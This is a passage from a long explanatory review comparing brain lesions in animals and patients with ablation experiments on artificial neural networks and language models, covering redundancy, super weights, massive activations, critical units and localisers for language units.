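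Their rats had learned to press a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart, to earn a drink. With practice, each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements. Earlier work in the same laboratory had shown that trained rats could still perform the sequence after their motor cortex was removed. But when Otchy and colleagues temporarily silenced the motor cortex with muscimol, it badly disrupted the movements.

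They investigated the reason in zebra finches, whose males learn a courtship song. A small brain area called Nif sends signals to another area, HVC, which controls the song. Silencing Nif with a drug badly distorted the song. Destroying Nif also distorted it at first, but the song recovered within days. Recordings from HVC showed that losing the input from Nif disrupted HVC's activity, and that the song recovered as this activity returned to normal. Otchy and colleagues think that neurons in HVC adjusted their own excitability to make up for the missing input.

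The bird could evidently sing without Nif, but suddenly losing Nif's input disrupted HVC. Nif played a role rather like that of *u* in the cat network. Setting *u* to zero ruins the answers because the rest of the calculation subtracts 10. If the network could change that 10 to 0, it would work again without *u*, and HVC may have done something similar.

An artificial network with fixed weights cannot make this adjustment, so an ordinary ablation is more like the first hour after a brain injury than the months that follow. Other regions taking over may also account for some of the later recovery. Replacing an activation with its mean comes closer to showing what the network would lose after adapting, because later layers still receive their usual level of input.

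### Damaged neurons that still fire

Ablation also switches a part off completely, while many injured neurons keep working, but badly. A blow to the head can make axons, the output fibres of neurons, swell in places, so that signals weaken or die out along the way. *Built to Last* (Delahunt, Maia and Kutz, 2018) compared this kind of injury with ablation in a computer model of a moth's sense of smell, calibrated against recordings from live moths.

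In their model, 15% of the swollen axons transmitted normally, 35% transmitted at half the normal rate, 35% transmitted nothing, and the remaining 15% lost a smaller part of their signal, assumed here to be 30%. For every 100 injured axons, the surviving signal is

(15 × 1) + (35 × 0.5) + (35 × 0) + (15 × 0.7) = 43

so about 57% of the signal is lost. Destroying an axon should therefore do about 1.75 times as much harm as making it swell, and destroying 20% of a population should be equivalent to injuring 35%.

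Delahunt and colleagues tested this prediction at two places, simulating more than 60 moths for each type and level of injury. They measured the harm at the end of the pathway, in a readout neuron whose activity would trigger behaviour. In the antennae, about 30,000 receptor neurons detect odours, and the brain pools their signals in groups of hundreds. The prediction held for injuries to these neurons, but this result was partly built into the model, which represented each pool as a single neuron and converted the swelling into an equivalent amount of ablation before applying it.

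The projection neurons, which carry the processed signals deeper into the brain, come from only about 60 clusters, each of which handles different information. In this smaller population, ablation did about 50% less harm, relative to swelling, than the conversion rate predicted. Delahunt and colleagues suggest that mild distortion of many signals was worse for the moth than complete loss of a few.

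For example, a neuron might fire if either of two inputs reaches 80% of full strength. Destroying one input makes no difference, because the other still triggers the neuron. Halving both inputs removes the same total amount of signal but silences the neuron completely. If the neuron instead needed both inputs to reach 40%, halving them would be harmless and destroying one would silence it. No single conversion rate between weakening inputs and destroying them can cover both arrangements.

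The moth study tested a simulation with a single readout neuron, so it doesn't prove that real injuries follow this pattern. But it does give a reason to expect ablation to mimic injury better in large groups of interchangeable neurons than in small groups of specialised ones.

### How the choice of damage changes the deficit

Psychologists who imitate brain damage in artificial networks have usually picked one kind of damage and assumed that others would give the same result. Guest and colleagues describe several early studies that supported this assumption. In a model of reading, for example, cutting connections, removing units and adding noise to the weights caused equivalent impairments.

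Lambon Ralph and colleagues challenged this in 2007 while trying to explain why two diseases that damage similar parts of the temporal lobes have different effects. People with semantic dementia tend to lose knowledge of all kinds of things, while people who have had herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, often find living things harder to name than manufactured objects. They proposed that the diseases do different kinds of damage to the same system. In their network, cutting connections impaired the naming of both categories about equally, whereas adding noise to the weights impaired the naming of animals more.

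Guest and colleagues tried to reproduce this using two training sets for the same kind of network. Each set described 48 things with 216 features, such as having fur. In both sets, animals resembled one another more than artefacts did, and this similarity was supposed to make animals vulnerable to noise. The team trained 20 networks on each set and damaged each network ten times at every level of severity.

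| Damage | First training set | Second training set |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | Both categories about equally impaired | Artefacts worse |
| Adding noise to weights | Animals worse | Animals worse, but by less |
| Removing units | Both about equally impaired | Artefacts slightly worse |
| Scaling weights down | Animals worse | Artefacts worse |

They reproduced the original contrast between the two diseases with the first set. With the second, cutting connections produced a deficit that neither disease typically causes, although some patients with damage elsewhere in the brain have it. When they generated 20 versions of the second set, the results for cutting connections and adding noise generally replicated, but those for removing units and scaling weights were less clear.

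The difference came largely from the number of features per animal, which the original explanation had not mentioned. Animals had about 42 features each in the first set and about 36 in the second, while the numbers for artefacts hardly differed. When Guest and colleagues gave the animals in the second set more features, the network behaved as it had with the first set, and animals no longer had an advantage over artefacts after connections were cut. The equal impairment that resembled semantic dementia therefore depended on how many features the animals happened to have.

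The type of damage mattered much less in another model, which had learned the steps for making tea and coffee. The team compared five kinds of damage, including noise added to activations, and four produced the same pattern of errors. Mild damage mostly caused mistakes at the boundaries between subtasks, such as after adding the sugar. The network tended to leave out a subtask when making coffee and to insert a coffee-making subtask when making tea. The fifth kind, scaling the weights, caused no errors until the weights had shrunk past a threshold, and then the network only left steps out.

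Guest and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot match a kind of simulated damage to a disease just because it produces the right symptoms. Some modellers have treated cut connections as damage to the brain's white matter, which is mostly fibres, and noise in the weights as damage to its grey matter, which contains the cell bodies. To support such a link, the same kind of simulated damage would have to reproduce the effects of the same kind of injury in several models, and other kinds of simulated damage would have to fail to reproduce them.

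## How much can each lose before it fails?

Brains and artificial networks can both lose many parts and degrade gracefully, meaning that their performance falls gradually as damage grows. Both can also fail after losing very few parts. The outcome depends on how many parts do the same work and on how the rest of the system uses their output.

### Why copies help

Suppose that *n* units all report the same signal *s*, and that each adds its own random error of typical size *σ*. When a later unit adds up their reports, the signals sum to *ns*. The errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of *n*. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

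*ns* / (*σ*√*n*) = √*n* × *s*/*σ*

If a lesion removes a fraction *f* of the units, (1 − *f*)*n* remain, and the ratio falls to √(1 − *f*) of its original value.

| Units removed | Signal-to-noise ratio left |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 32% |

If the units' errors are independent, losing half of the units lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by only about 29%. If the errors are partly shared, the loss is smaller, but only because the extra units were adding little. For example, with 100 units and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, the ratio is about 3 times that of a single unit, compared with 10 times for independent errors. Losing half of these units lowers the ratio by about 4%.

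The formula also assumes that the later unit can adjust to a weaker summed signal. Removing half of the units halves that signal. If the later unit responds only when the sum exceeds 60% of its normal level, it stops responding, even though the surviving units still carry good information.

A chain of parts that each do a different, necessary job fails if any one part is lost. If a lesion destroys each part independently with a probability of 10%, a chain of ten parts survives with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If there are instead three interchangeable parts, any one of which is enough, the lesion destroys all three with a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1%.

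### Lashley's rats

Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, destroyed parts of rats' cerebral cortex either before or after training them to run mazes. He later examined slices of their brains to work out how much cortex each rat had lost. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he reported that rats with larger lesions made more errors, and that the location of the lesion hardly mattered. In his most difficult maze, which had eight blind alleys, the correlation between lesion size and the number of errors during learning was about 0.75. It was weaker in easier mazes.

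Lashley drew two principles from this work. According to mass action, performance on a complex task depends on how much cortex remains. According to equipotentiality, any part of a functional area can do the work of the whole area. He didn't extend equipotentiality to the entire cortex, since rats that lost their visual cortex could no longer tell shapes apart. But some rats could still do so with about a fiftieth of their visual cortex left.

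The psychologist Walter Hunter objected in 1930 that a rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. A larger lesion is likely to damage more of these senses, so errors would increase with the size of the lesion even if each sense had its own place in the cortex. Lashley replied with experiments on blind rats. Damage to their visual cortex still made them forget the maze, so that area must have contributed something besides sight. However, his larger lesions often reached beneath the cortex to the hippocampus, which later researchers found important for learning places.

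Hunter's objection applies to artificial networks too. A smooth decline in an overall score doesn't show that the parts are interchangeable, because the score may combine several abilities that fail one after another.

### Losing half of the dopamine neurons

Parkinson's disease kills neurons in the substantia nigra, a small midbrain region that supplies dopamine to the striatum, which helps control movement. By the time a patient notices stiffness or a tremor, many of these neurons have already died.

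Nobody can count these neurons in a living patient, so Fearnley and Lees (1991) counted them after death, in a thin slice of the substantia nigra from 20 patients who had had Parkinson's disease for different lengths of time and 36 people without it. Working back to when symptoms began, they calculated that patients had lost about 48% of the neurons overall and 68% in the worst-affected part. Later estimates that allow more fully for normal ageing put the overall loss nearer 30%. The loss of dopamine in the striatum is greater, traditionally estimated at roughly 70 to 80%, probably because the ends of the axons fail before the cell bodies die.

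The wiring helps to explain this tolerance. Matsuda and colleagues (2009) traced single dopamine neurons in rats and found that each one branched through about 3% of the striatum on average. They estimated that roughly 100 to 200 dopamine neurons influence each neuron there, so the death of a few leaves no part of the striatum without dopamine. The surviving neurons also increase their output as the disease develops over years, so losing the same number of cells suddenly might well have a worse effect.

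### A rhythm that stops

The preBötzinger complex, a cluster of neurons in the brainstem, generates the rhythm of breathing. A thin slice of a newborn mouse's brainstem that contains this cluster keeps producing the rhythm in a dish, where researchers can record it from the nerve that drives the tongue.

Hayes, Wang and Del Negro (2012) used a laser to kill rhythmically active neurons in such slices one at a time. The rhythm slowed and weakened as more neurons died, and it stopped after an average of 120 deaths. They estimated that about 82% of the neurons that generate the rhythm were still intact. Killing neurons in other breathing regions weakened the output but did not slow the rhythm. In 2014 the same laboratory targeted a single genetic class of neurons in the complex, and the rhythm stopped permanently after an average of 85 deaths, about 15% of the estimated population.

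If these neurons were independent copies, losing 18% of them would lower the signal-to-noise ratio by only about 9%. But they excite one another, and each breath begins when activity spreads through the group. Suppose each active neuron sets off 1.15 others on average, so activity grows. If 15% of the neurons die, each active neuron sets off only 1.15 × 0.85 = 0.98 others, and the activity dies out. The real circuit is more complicated, but the example shows how a population of similar neurons can have a sharp limit on how many it can lose.

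The limit may be higher in a living animal, where the complex receives excitation from elsewhere in the brain. Gray and colleagues (2001) injected rats with a toxin that kills one type of neuron in the complex. When the toxin destroyed nearly all of these neurons on both sides, about 600 cells, the rats' breathing became severely irregular. Destroying them on only one side did not have this effect.

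### Removing weights and layers

Artificial networks can often lose most of their weights and still work. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports that researchers have removed more than 85% of a network's parameters with minimal loss of performance. Engineers who prune networks this heavily usually retrain them as they go, so some of the tolerance comes from relearning. The paper also notes that networks that generalise well withstand damage better than those that memorise their training data.

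The limit is lower without retraining. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Jaiswal and colleagues, who deleted the smallest weights from large pretrained transformers in a single step. The networks still worked after losing 30 to 50% of their weights, but their performance collapsed rapidly beyond a threshold.

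Researchers can also delete whole layers. In *What Matters in Transformers?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the numbers entering each layer of a language model with the numbers leaving it. Layers that changed the numbers least were the first to go. The team published a journal version of the work as *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026). The preprint gives these average scores on eight tests:

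| Model | Intact | 8 attention layers removed | 8 feed-forward layers removed | 8 whole blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B (40 blocks) | 68.2 | 68.1 | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| Mistral-7B (32 blocks) | 70.3 | 69.8 | 53.4 | 58.6 |

Both models could lose eight attention layers almost without effect, but not eight feed-forward layers. Larger models tolerated greater losses. On a set of four tests, Llama-3-70B scored 75.1 when intact and 73.3 after losing half of its 80 attention layers, while Llama-3-8B fell from 67.6 to 55.4 after losing half of its 32.

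Llama-3-8B declined unevenly as it lost attention layers. Its average score was still 65.8 after 12 were removed, but only 38.6 after 20, where guessing would average about 31. Between the 12th and 16th removals, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, fell from 63.9 to 38.2, while its score on a test of what pronouns refer to fell only from 77.8 to 72.8.

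The residual stream explains much of this tolerance, because deleting one layer leaves the contributions of the others in place. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any single layer of a transformer except the first made its predictions only very slightly worse. Experiments in 2016 had found the same robustness in image networks whose layers add to a running total, but not in networks without this design.

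Even so, a layer that looks redundant on one measure may not be redundant on another. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* compared seven ways of searching for removable layers in three families of models. The layers that seemed dispensable depended on the search's objective, so there may be no universal ranking of layers. He, Sun and colleagues also used only multiple-choice tests, and a damaged model can sometimes pick the right answer from a list when it can no longer write properly.

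### Three neurons out of a billion

In 2024 Yu, Wang and colleagues reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting one weight can destroy a language model's ability to produce meaningful text. In Llama-7B, removing this "super weight" had that effect, while removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, did little harm.

Researchers usually measure this kind of collapse by perplexity, which is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the actual next words of a text. A model that gives each of those words a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Subramanian and colleagues deleted the published super weights from five models, one to six in each, and perplexity rose sharply in all five. In OLMo-7B, deleting two weights raised it from 9.6 to about 42,000. But the model's score on a four-choice science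 test fell only from 73% to 61%, so a multiple-choice test can miss much of the damage.

The same team deleted the two largest candidate weights from each of five other models, saw no effect, and concluded that super weights are not universal. But in these models they chose weights by size, whereas the original method identifies them by the sudden spikes in activation they produce, so the team may have missed the important ones.

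Another study, *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), supports this explanation. The researchers looked for critical neurons, meaning individual units, in 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to a short text 100 times and ranked the units by how much their activations changed. They then set units to zero one after another, starting from the top of the ranking, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Every model reached this point after losing between 3 and 45 units. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had survived the loss of its two largest weights in the other study, rose in perplexity from 12 to about 400 after losing 11 units.

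In the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, silencing just three of more than 1.1 billion units raised perplexity from 10 to about 22,000. This model and two others of similar size then scored zero on all seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. One test was a four-choice science exam on which random guessing would earn about 25%, so the models can't have been giving usable answers. By contrast, silencing up to 1,000 random units raised perplexity only gradually.

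In two small models, the team silenced every combination of the four critical units. Llama-3.2-1B normally had a perplexity of 17.9. Silencing any one of the four raised it to 18.5 at most, and silencing any three raised it to 24.9 at most, but silencing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Any one of the four units is therefore nearly enough, but the rest of the model cannot make up for losing all four.

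In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2025) found similar units in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Zeroing four units in its language part reduced its output to nonsense or nothing, whereas zeroing random units had almost no effect. By contrast, the team had to silence 17 to 30% of the units in the part that processes images before the model's descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and even then the model wrote fluently.

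A second model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after losing between 1,000 and 14,400 units, depending on the kind of object in the pictures. It may not be that much tougher than LLaVA, because Lu and colleagues ranked the two models' units by different formulas and acknowledge that their method may not find the smallest critical set. InstructBLIP's language part also descends from Llama-7B, the model that one missing weight could disable.

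### What the critical parts do

Super weights sit in feed-forward layers, mostly early ones, and each produces an enormous activation that stays in the residual stream through later layers. According to Apple, the activation's size and position are the same for every prompt. Super weights do not seem to store any particular knowledge. Removing one makes the model much more likely to produce very common words such as "the" and less likely to produce words that carry meaning.

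Other researchers call these values massive activations. A model typically has fewer than ten of them, and they can be thousands of times larger than ordinary activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they appear abruptly in a single layer.

They often arise at the first token of a text, where they affect attention. An attention head scores each available position, converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and mixes information from the positions in those proportions. The shares must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, so many heads give most of their attention to the first token, from which they take almost no information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

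Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 6 and three irrelevant words a score of 0. Each token's share of attention is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score, so the first token receives 403/(403 + 3), or about 99%, and the head contributes almost nothing. If a lesion reduces the first token's score to 0, each token receives 25%, and three quarters of the head's output now comes from irrelevant words. When this happens in many heads, they add a lot of unwanted information to the residual stream. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that removing the feed-forward output that creates the massive activation in Llama-3-8B eliminated the attention sinks.

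The size of the collapse also depends on the method of ablation. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which setting massive activations to zero badly damaged a model, but setting them to their mean made almost no difference. Like *u* in the cat-and-dog network, they supply a constant that the rest of the calculation needs. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that massive activations do not form during training if engineers build such a constant explicitly into the attention mechanism.

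The critical units found by Qin and colleagues may work in the same way. They lie mainly in the outputs of feed-forward layers, as massive activations do. Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity of 1.6 million also suggests spoofing. Giving equal probability to all of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would produce a perplexity of only about 128,000, so the damaged model must have been confidently wrong. However, when the team silenced units in order of activation size, silencing even 1,000 did comparatively little harm. The team also argues that its critical units are not just numerical outliers, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors, but not unusually large activations. Replacing the critical units' activations with their means would be a more direct test.

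*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a paradox that such redundant models can collapse after so little damage. The two findings are compatible if the critical parts supply a constant, because a model can spread its knowledge over billions of weights while nearly all of its layers depend on one value that a few weights produce.

### Is anything in the brain comparable?

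Qin and colleagues liken their critical units to neurons described by the neuroscientist Yuri Arshavsky, who argued in 2001 that small numbers of genetically distinct neurons have a major influence on particular brain functions. His argument does not show that losing three neurons can disable a human brain, and nobody else has shown this. Searching for such neurons directly would be very hard because, as Barrett and colleagues noted, neuroscientists can rarely ablate single neurons in a living brain.

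Ordinary cell death gives some indirect evidence about whether human thought depends on just a few neurons. If it depended on one particular neuron, and ageing killed a random 5% of neurons, one person in 20 would suddenly lose the ability to think, which doesn't happen. But if three neurons backed one another up, as the units in the language models do, only one person in 8,000 would lose all three, and doctors might not recognise the cause. A single critical neuron is therefore very unlikely, but the evidence against a small critical group is weaker.

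There is also reason to expect brains to avoid such dependence, because neurons die and synapses fail throughout life, and an animal that relied on a handful of cells would be at risk. Developers now usually train large language models without dropout, and nothing in that training penalises reliance on a single weight.

The preBötzinger complex is a better comparison, since the loss of around a hundred neurons can stop its rhythm in a slice. But the complex generates a changing pattern, whereas a massive activation stays constant. The brainstem's arousal system may be closer in function, because it keeps the cortex active without supplying the content of thought. Fischer and colleagues (2016) compared brainstem injuries in 12 patients who fell into a coma and 24 who did not. One small area in the upper brainstem was damaged in ten of the coma patients and only one of the others. A small injury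 there can shut down a largely intact cortex, although even that area contains far more than three neurons.

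## Are functions found in particular places?

A small injury to the brainstem can put someone in a coma, but this doesn't mean that thinking happens in the brainstem. When researchers call a function "localised", they may be making any of three claims, each of which can be true without the others. The first is that some neurons or units are selective, responding more strongly to faces, say, than to anything else. The second is that the units are causally important for one function, so that removing them impairs face recognition, for example, but nothing else. The third is that the units lie near one another.

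### Selective units that a network can spare

Much of what neuroscientists know about vision comes from studying selective neurons, such as cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle. But Barrett and colleagues point out that cells with such clear preferences are relatively uncommon, and that cells with ambiguous preferences often carry a lot of information about the task.

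Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether selective units matter more than others in three image classifiers. They measured selectivity with an index adapted from neuroscience. Let *m* be a unit's average activation for the category it responds to most, and *r* its average for all the other categories:

selectivity = (*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

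A unit whose average response is 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and one that responds only to dogs scores 1.

The team then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network became. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095. In a network that sorted small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Pooling the layers could explain part of this negative correlation, because selectivity rose with depth while the early layers mattered most. When the team analysed each layer separately, the early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship and the later ones showed none. The highly selective units were not clearly the important ones in any network.

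The same experiments linked robustness with generalisation, which is how well a network handles images it was not trained on. Networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than normally trained networks as the team removed more units. Among 200 networks of identical design trained on correctly labelled photographs, the five that generalised best also withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random lesion is more likely to damage a part in use.

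Memorising networks trained with dropout could also look robust. They withstood losing roughly the fraction of units that dropout had switched off in training, but beyond that they deteriorated much faster than networks trained on true labels. This adds to the doubts about the robot study, whose lesions were smaller than its dropout rate.

### The unit that responds to beds

Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units might be misleading. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the ablations but measured the loss of accuracy for each category separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, and one of its units responded mainly to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels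 and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered the network's accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points.

The two studies are compatible because overall accuracy is an average. With 365 equally common categories, a loss of 23 points in one of them lowers the average by 23/365, or about 0.06 points. Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's importance to the whole task, while Zhou and colleagues measured its importance to the category whose accuracy fell most. For more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer (the last layer made of image filters), removing the unit lowered accuracy in at least one category by over 10 points.

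The largest of 365 losses will be fairly big by luck alone, so this result needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues made one by deleting random mixtures of the layer's units instead of single units. They picked the worst-hit category in the same way, so luck should have inflated both figures. Deleting single units still damaged particular categories more than deleting random mixtures did.

A unit's selectivity also helped to predict which category would suffer most from its removal. A simple classifier using the units' selectivity scores chose the right category out of 365 for 38% of the units in networks it had not been trained on. Selectivity was less useful for predicting the severity of the damage. According to Barrett and colleagues, its correlation with the loss in the worst-affected category had a magnitude of only about 0.22, because many selective units were unimportant even for their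 preferred category.

### Do networks need selective units at all?

A trained network may rely on units that it could have learned to do without, as DETR does with its encoder. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), by Leavitt and Morcos, therefore penalized selectivity during training instead of ablating units afterwards, so the network had to learn the task with less selective units. One photo classifier became 2.5 times less selective without losing accuracy, and another became slightly more accurate. Rewarding selectivity made every network perform worse. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up in which less selective networks were also more robust to naturally degraded images.

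An image network can therefore depend on a unit that responds to beds, even though it could have learned its task without one. Training also affects how much a network depends on single units. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer, the largest drop in performance from removing a single unit there became much smaller, and fewer units matched a recognisable concept. The layer still contained the information, but it was spread across more units.

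Removing units one at a time can also miss a function that many units share. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examined a language model with a unit that distinguished grammatical words, such as "of", from words with more content. Removing the unit barely changed the model's predictions. The model did use the distinction, but many units carried it at once. Measuring its importance required removing a direction, the combination of activations that carried the distinction, from all those units together.

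A function can also depend on only a few units. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) studied an older kind of language model, which read Italian one word at a time. The models had to choose a word that matched the grammatical gender of an earlier noun when a noun of the other gender stood in between. Across 20 such models, removing three of 1,300 units reduced accuracy to between 52% and 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

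### Active in many areas, needed in a few

During a task, activity often spreads across far more of the brain than the task requires. Zatka-Haas and colleagues (2021) trained mice to compare two striped patterns and turn a wheel to show which had the higher contrast. Activity related to the movement spread across the whole upper surface of the cortex. The team then used light to silence one site at a time. This biased the mice's choices only when the site was in the visual cortex or in a frontal area called the secondary motor cortex, which were also the areas that carried information about the patterns.

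Most of the cortical activity was therefore a poor guide to causal importance, just as selectivity was in the image networks. But the two methods matched well when the researchers looked at information about the patterns, since silencing had the largest effect at the sites with the most of this information.

How many areas a mouse needs depends on the task. Pinto and colleagues (2019) had mice run down a virtual corridor and turn left or right at the end. When a visible marker showed which way to turn, the mice did worse only if one of a few areas was silenced. When they had to keep track of which side of the corridor had more towers, silencing almost any of the areas tested impaired them to some degree. As in other silencing experiments, part of the impairment may have come from suddenly disturbing areas that depend on the silenced one.

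### Separate systems for faces and objects

The human brain has areas that respond more to faces than to other objects, and damage near them can leave a person unable to recognise familiar faces. Dobs and colleagues (2022) asked whether an artificial network would separate recognising faces from recognising objects without being designed to. They first trained one network on faces alone and another on objects alone. Each did poorly at the other's task, which suggests the two tasks benefit from different features.

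They then trained the network that had to do both tasks. Different lesions of its later layers produced the double dissociation mentioned earlier. They chose which filters to remove by ranking those in each layer by how much harm their removal did, which measured causal importance directly rather than selectivity.

Ranking filters by the damage caused by removing them tends to produce some separation even in a network whose parts all do mixed work. The early layers are a useful control, because the same procedure produced little separation there. The separation in the later layers must therefore reflect something about how the network had become organised. Other categories the team tried, including food and cars, separated from general object recognition to varying degrees.

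The network's training didn't directly reward separation, so the experiment supports the idea that specialisation for faces can arise simply because it is a good way of doing both tasks. The experiment can't explain why the brain's face-selective cells lie in patches, because the network had no spatially distinct face area.

### Looking for a language network

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas with a short test called a localiser. They scan the brain while the person reads sentences and then lists of made-up words, and pick out the places that respond more to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave the same test to language models. They recorded the residual stream after each block, treating each number in it as a unit, and used a statistical test to find the 1% of units whose activations were most reliably larger in magnitude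 for sentences than for made-up words.

With these units set to zero, Mistral-7B responded to the prompt "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool" over and over. With the same number of random units set to zero, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Across ten models, removing 0.125% of the units, chosen for their selectivity, clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while removing random units had little effect.

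The same approach worked less well for other abilities. The team looked for reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about mistaken beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the reasoning units had the expected effect in only three of ten models, and removing the social units did so in only four.

### Language units or outliers?

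Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, argue that the language units may not be a language network. A localiser that compares activation sizes is likely to pick out the few units with unusually large activations. As with massive activations, setting these outliers to zero would break the model whatever their function. Random units are not a fair comparison, because a random 1% will probably miss most of the outliers.

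The objection is plausible but not conclusive. The localiser divides each difference by how much the unit's activation varies, so a large activation alone isn't enough for a unit to be selected. Removing random units with equally large activations would test the objection more directly.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) partly answered this question for grammar in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. For each of 67 grammatical rules, they found the 1% of units that best separated correct sentences from incorrect ones. The units chosen from one half of the sentences overlapped by 63 to 95% with those chosen from the other half. When the team instead labelled correct sentences at random as "correct" or "incorrect", the overlap was only about 1%. If the selection method picked the same outlier units regardless of the input, those units would have appeared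 in both halves of this control as well. The control does not rule out outliers that react slightly to any real difference between sentences.

Removing the grammar units lowered accuracy on the matching rule by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. Replacing activations with their mean instead of zero also hurt performance more when applied to the selected units than to random ones, so zeroing alone cannot explain the result. But the loss ranged from 20.9 points in a Gemma model to 0.8 in a DeepSeek model. Ablation did not cause the largest losses on the rules with the most consistent units, which again shows that reliable selectivity differs from causal importance.

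The evidence is weaker still for social and mathematical reasoning. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) compared the units selected by a localiser with random units and with the least active ones. Removing the least active units sometimes did more harm than removing the selected ones, and removing units selected for mathematics often harmed social reasoning more than removing those selected for social reasoning. A localiser can also give consistent results without finding the only relevant units. In *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), eight localisers tested on 20 models selected units reproducibly, but different localisers could select different sets.

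### One language system or several?

Some researchers have looked for units that serve a single language. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) removed parts of six multilingual models. Removing a core that served all the languages disrupted every language. Removing the parts specific to one language did milder damage, mostly to that language, and made the model worse at predicting brain activity in that language's speakers. Removing the parts for English or French affected predictions for speakers of the other more than predictions for Chinese speakers.

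*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found a less clear pattern in 17 models. Removing the units most important for Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but removing those most important for English reliably harmed English more than Chinese in only five. The measure of importance used to choose the units also affected which language appeared to have its own units and how cleanly they separated.

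Hanna and colleagues used a different method to look for a general language system. They searched for circuits, small sets of connections between a model's parts that are enough to perform a task. To test a circuit, they ran the model on a prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet" and replaced the signals on every connection outside the circuit with signals from "The key on the cabinet". If the model still gave "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit was sufficient for the task, which an ordinary lesion does not test.

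In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the team found circuits for five tasks about the form of language, such as agreement between subject and verb, and five that required knowledge or reasoning, such as naming a country's capital. If the models had a single system for the form of language, the circuits for the language-form tasks should have shared many connections. To measure overlap, the team divided the number of connections two circuits shared by the number found in at least one of them. For example, two circuits of 100 connections with 26 in common score 26/174, or about 0.15. The median score was 0.15 for pairs of language-form tasks, only slightly above the 0.11 for pairs that mixed the two groups.

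Yet when the researchers used one task's circuit for another task, circuits for language form did better on other language-form tasks than on knowledge or reasoning tasks. Perhaps a few shared connections account for much of this performance. The models seem to have some common mechanisms for language, but these do not look like one distinct network.

The separation is clearer in people. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite studies of patients with damaged language areas who could still calculate, reason and work out what other people believed. In one of these studies, Varley and colleagues (2005) tested three men with large left-hemisphere lesions who had severe difficulty with grammar but could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets. A language model cannot easily show the same pattern, because it receives even arithmetic problems as text. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge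 that a model without its language units can no longer understand any question, so it fails at everything.

### Why position means little in most artificial networks

The language areas of the brain occupy particular parts of the cortex. The units of an ordinary artificial layer also have positions in the order the computer stores them, but that order does not affect what the network does.

Suppose that two units in a layer have activations of 4 and 1, and that a later unit multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 2. It receives

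(0.5 × 4) + (2 × 1) = 4

If an experimenter swaps the two units and moves all their incoming and outgoing connections with them, the later unit receives

(2 × 1) + (0.5 × 4) = 4

Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the sum, because the order of addition doesn't matter. This holds for every input and any number of swaps, a property called permutation symmetry. The layer of 20 units in the digit network of Meyes and colleagues has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, all of which compute the same thing. Training starts from random weights and doesn't favour any order, so the groupings in the robot study were arbitrary.

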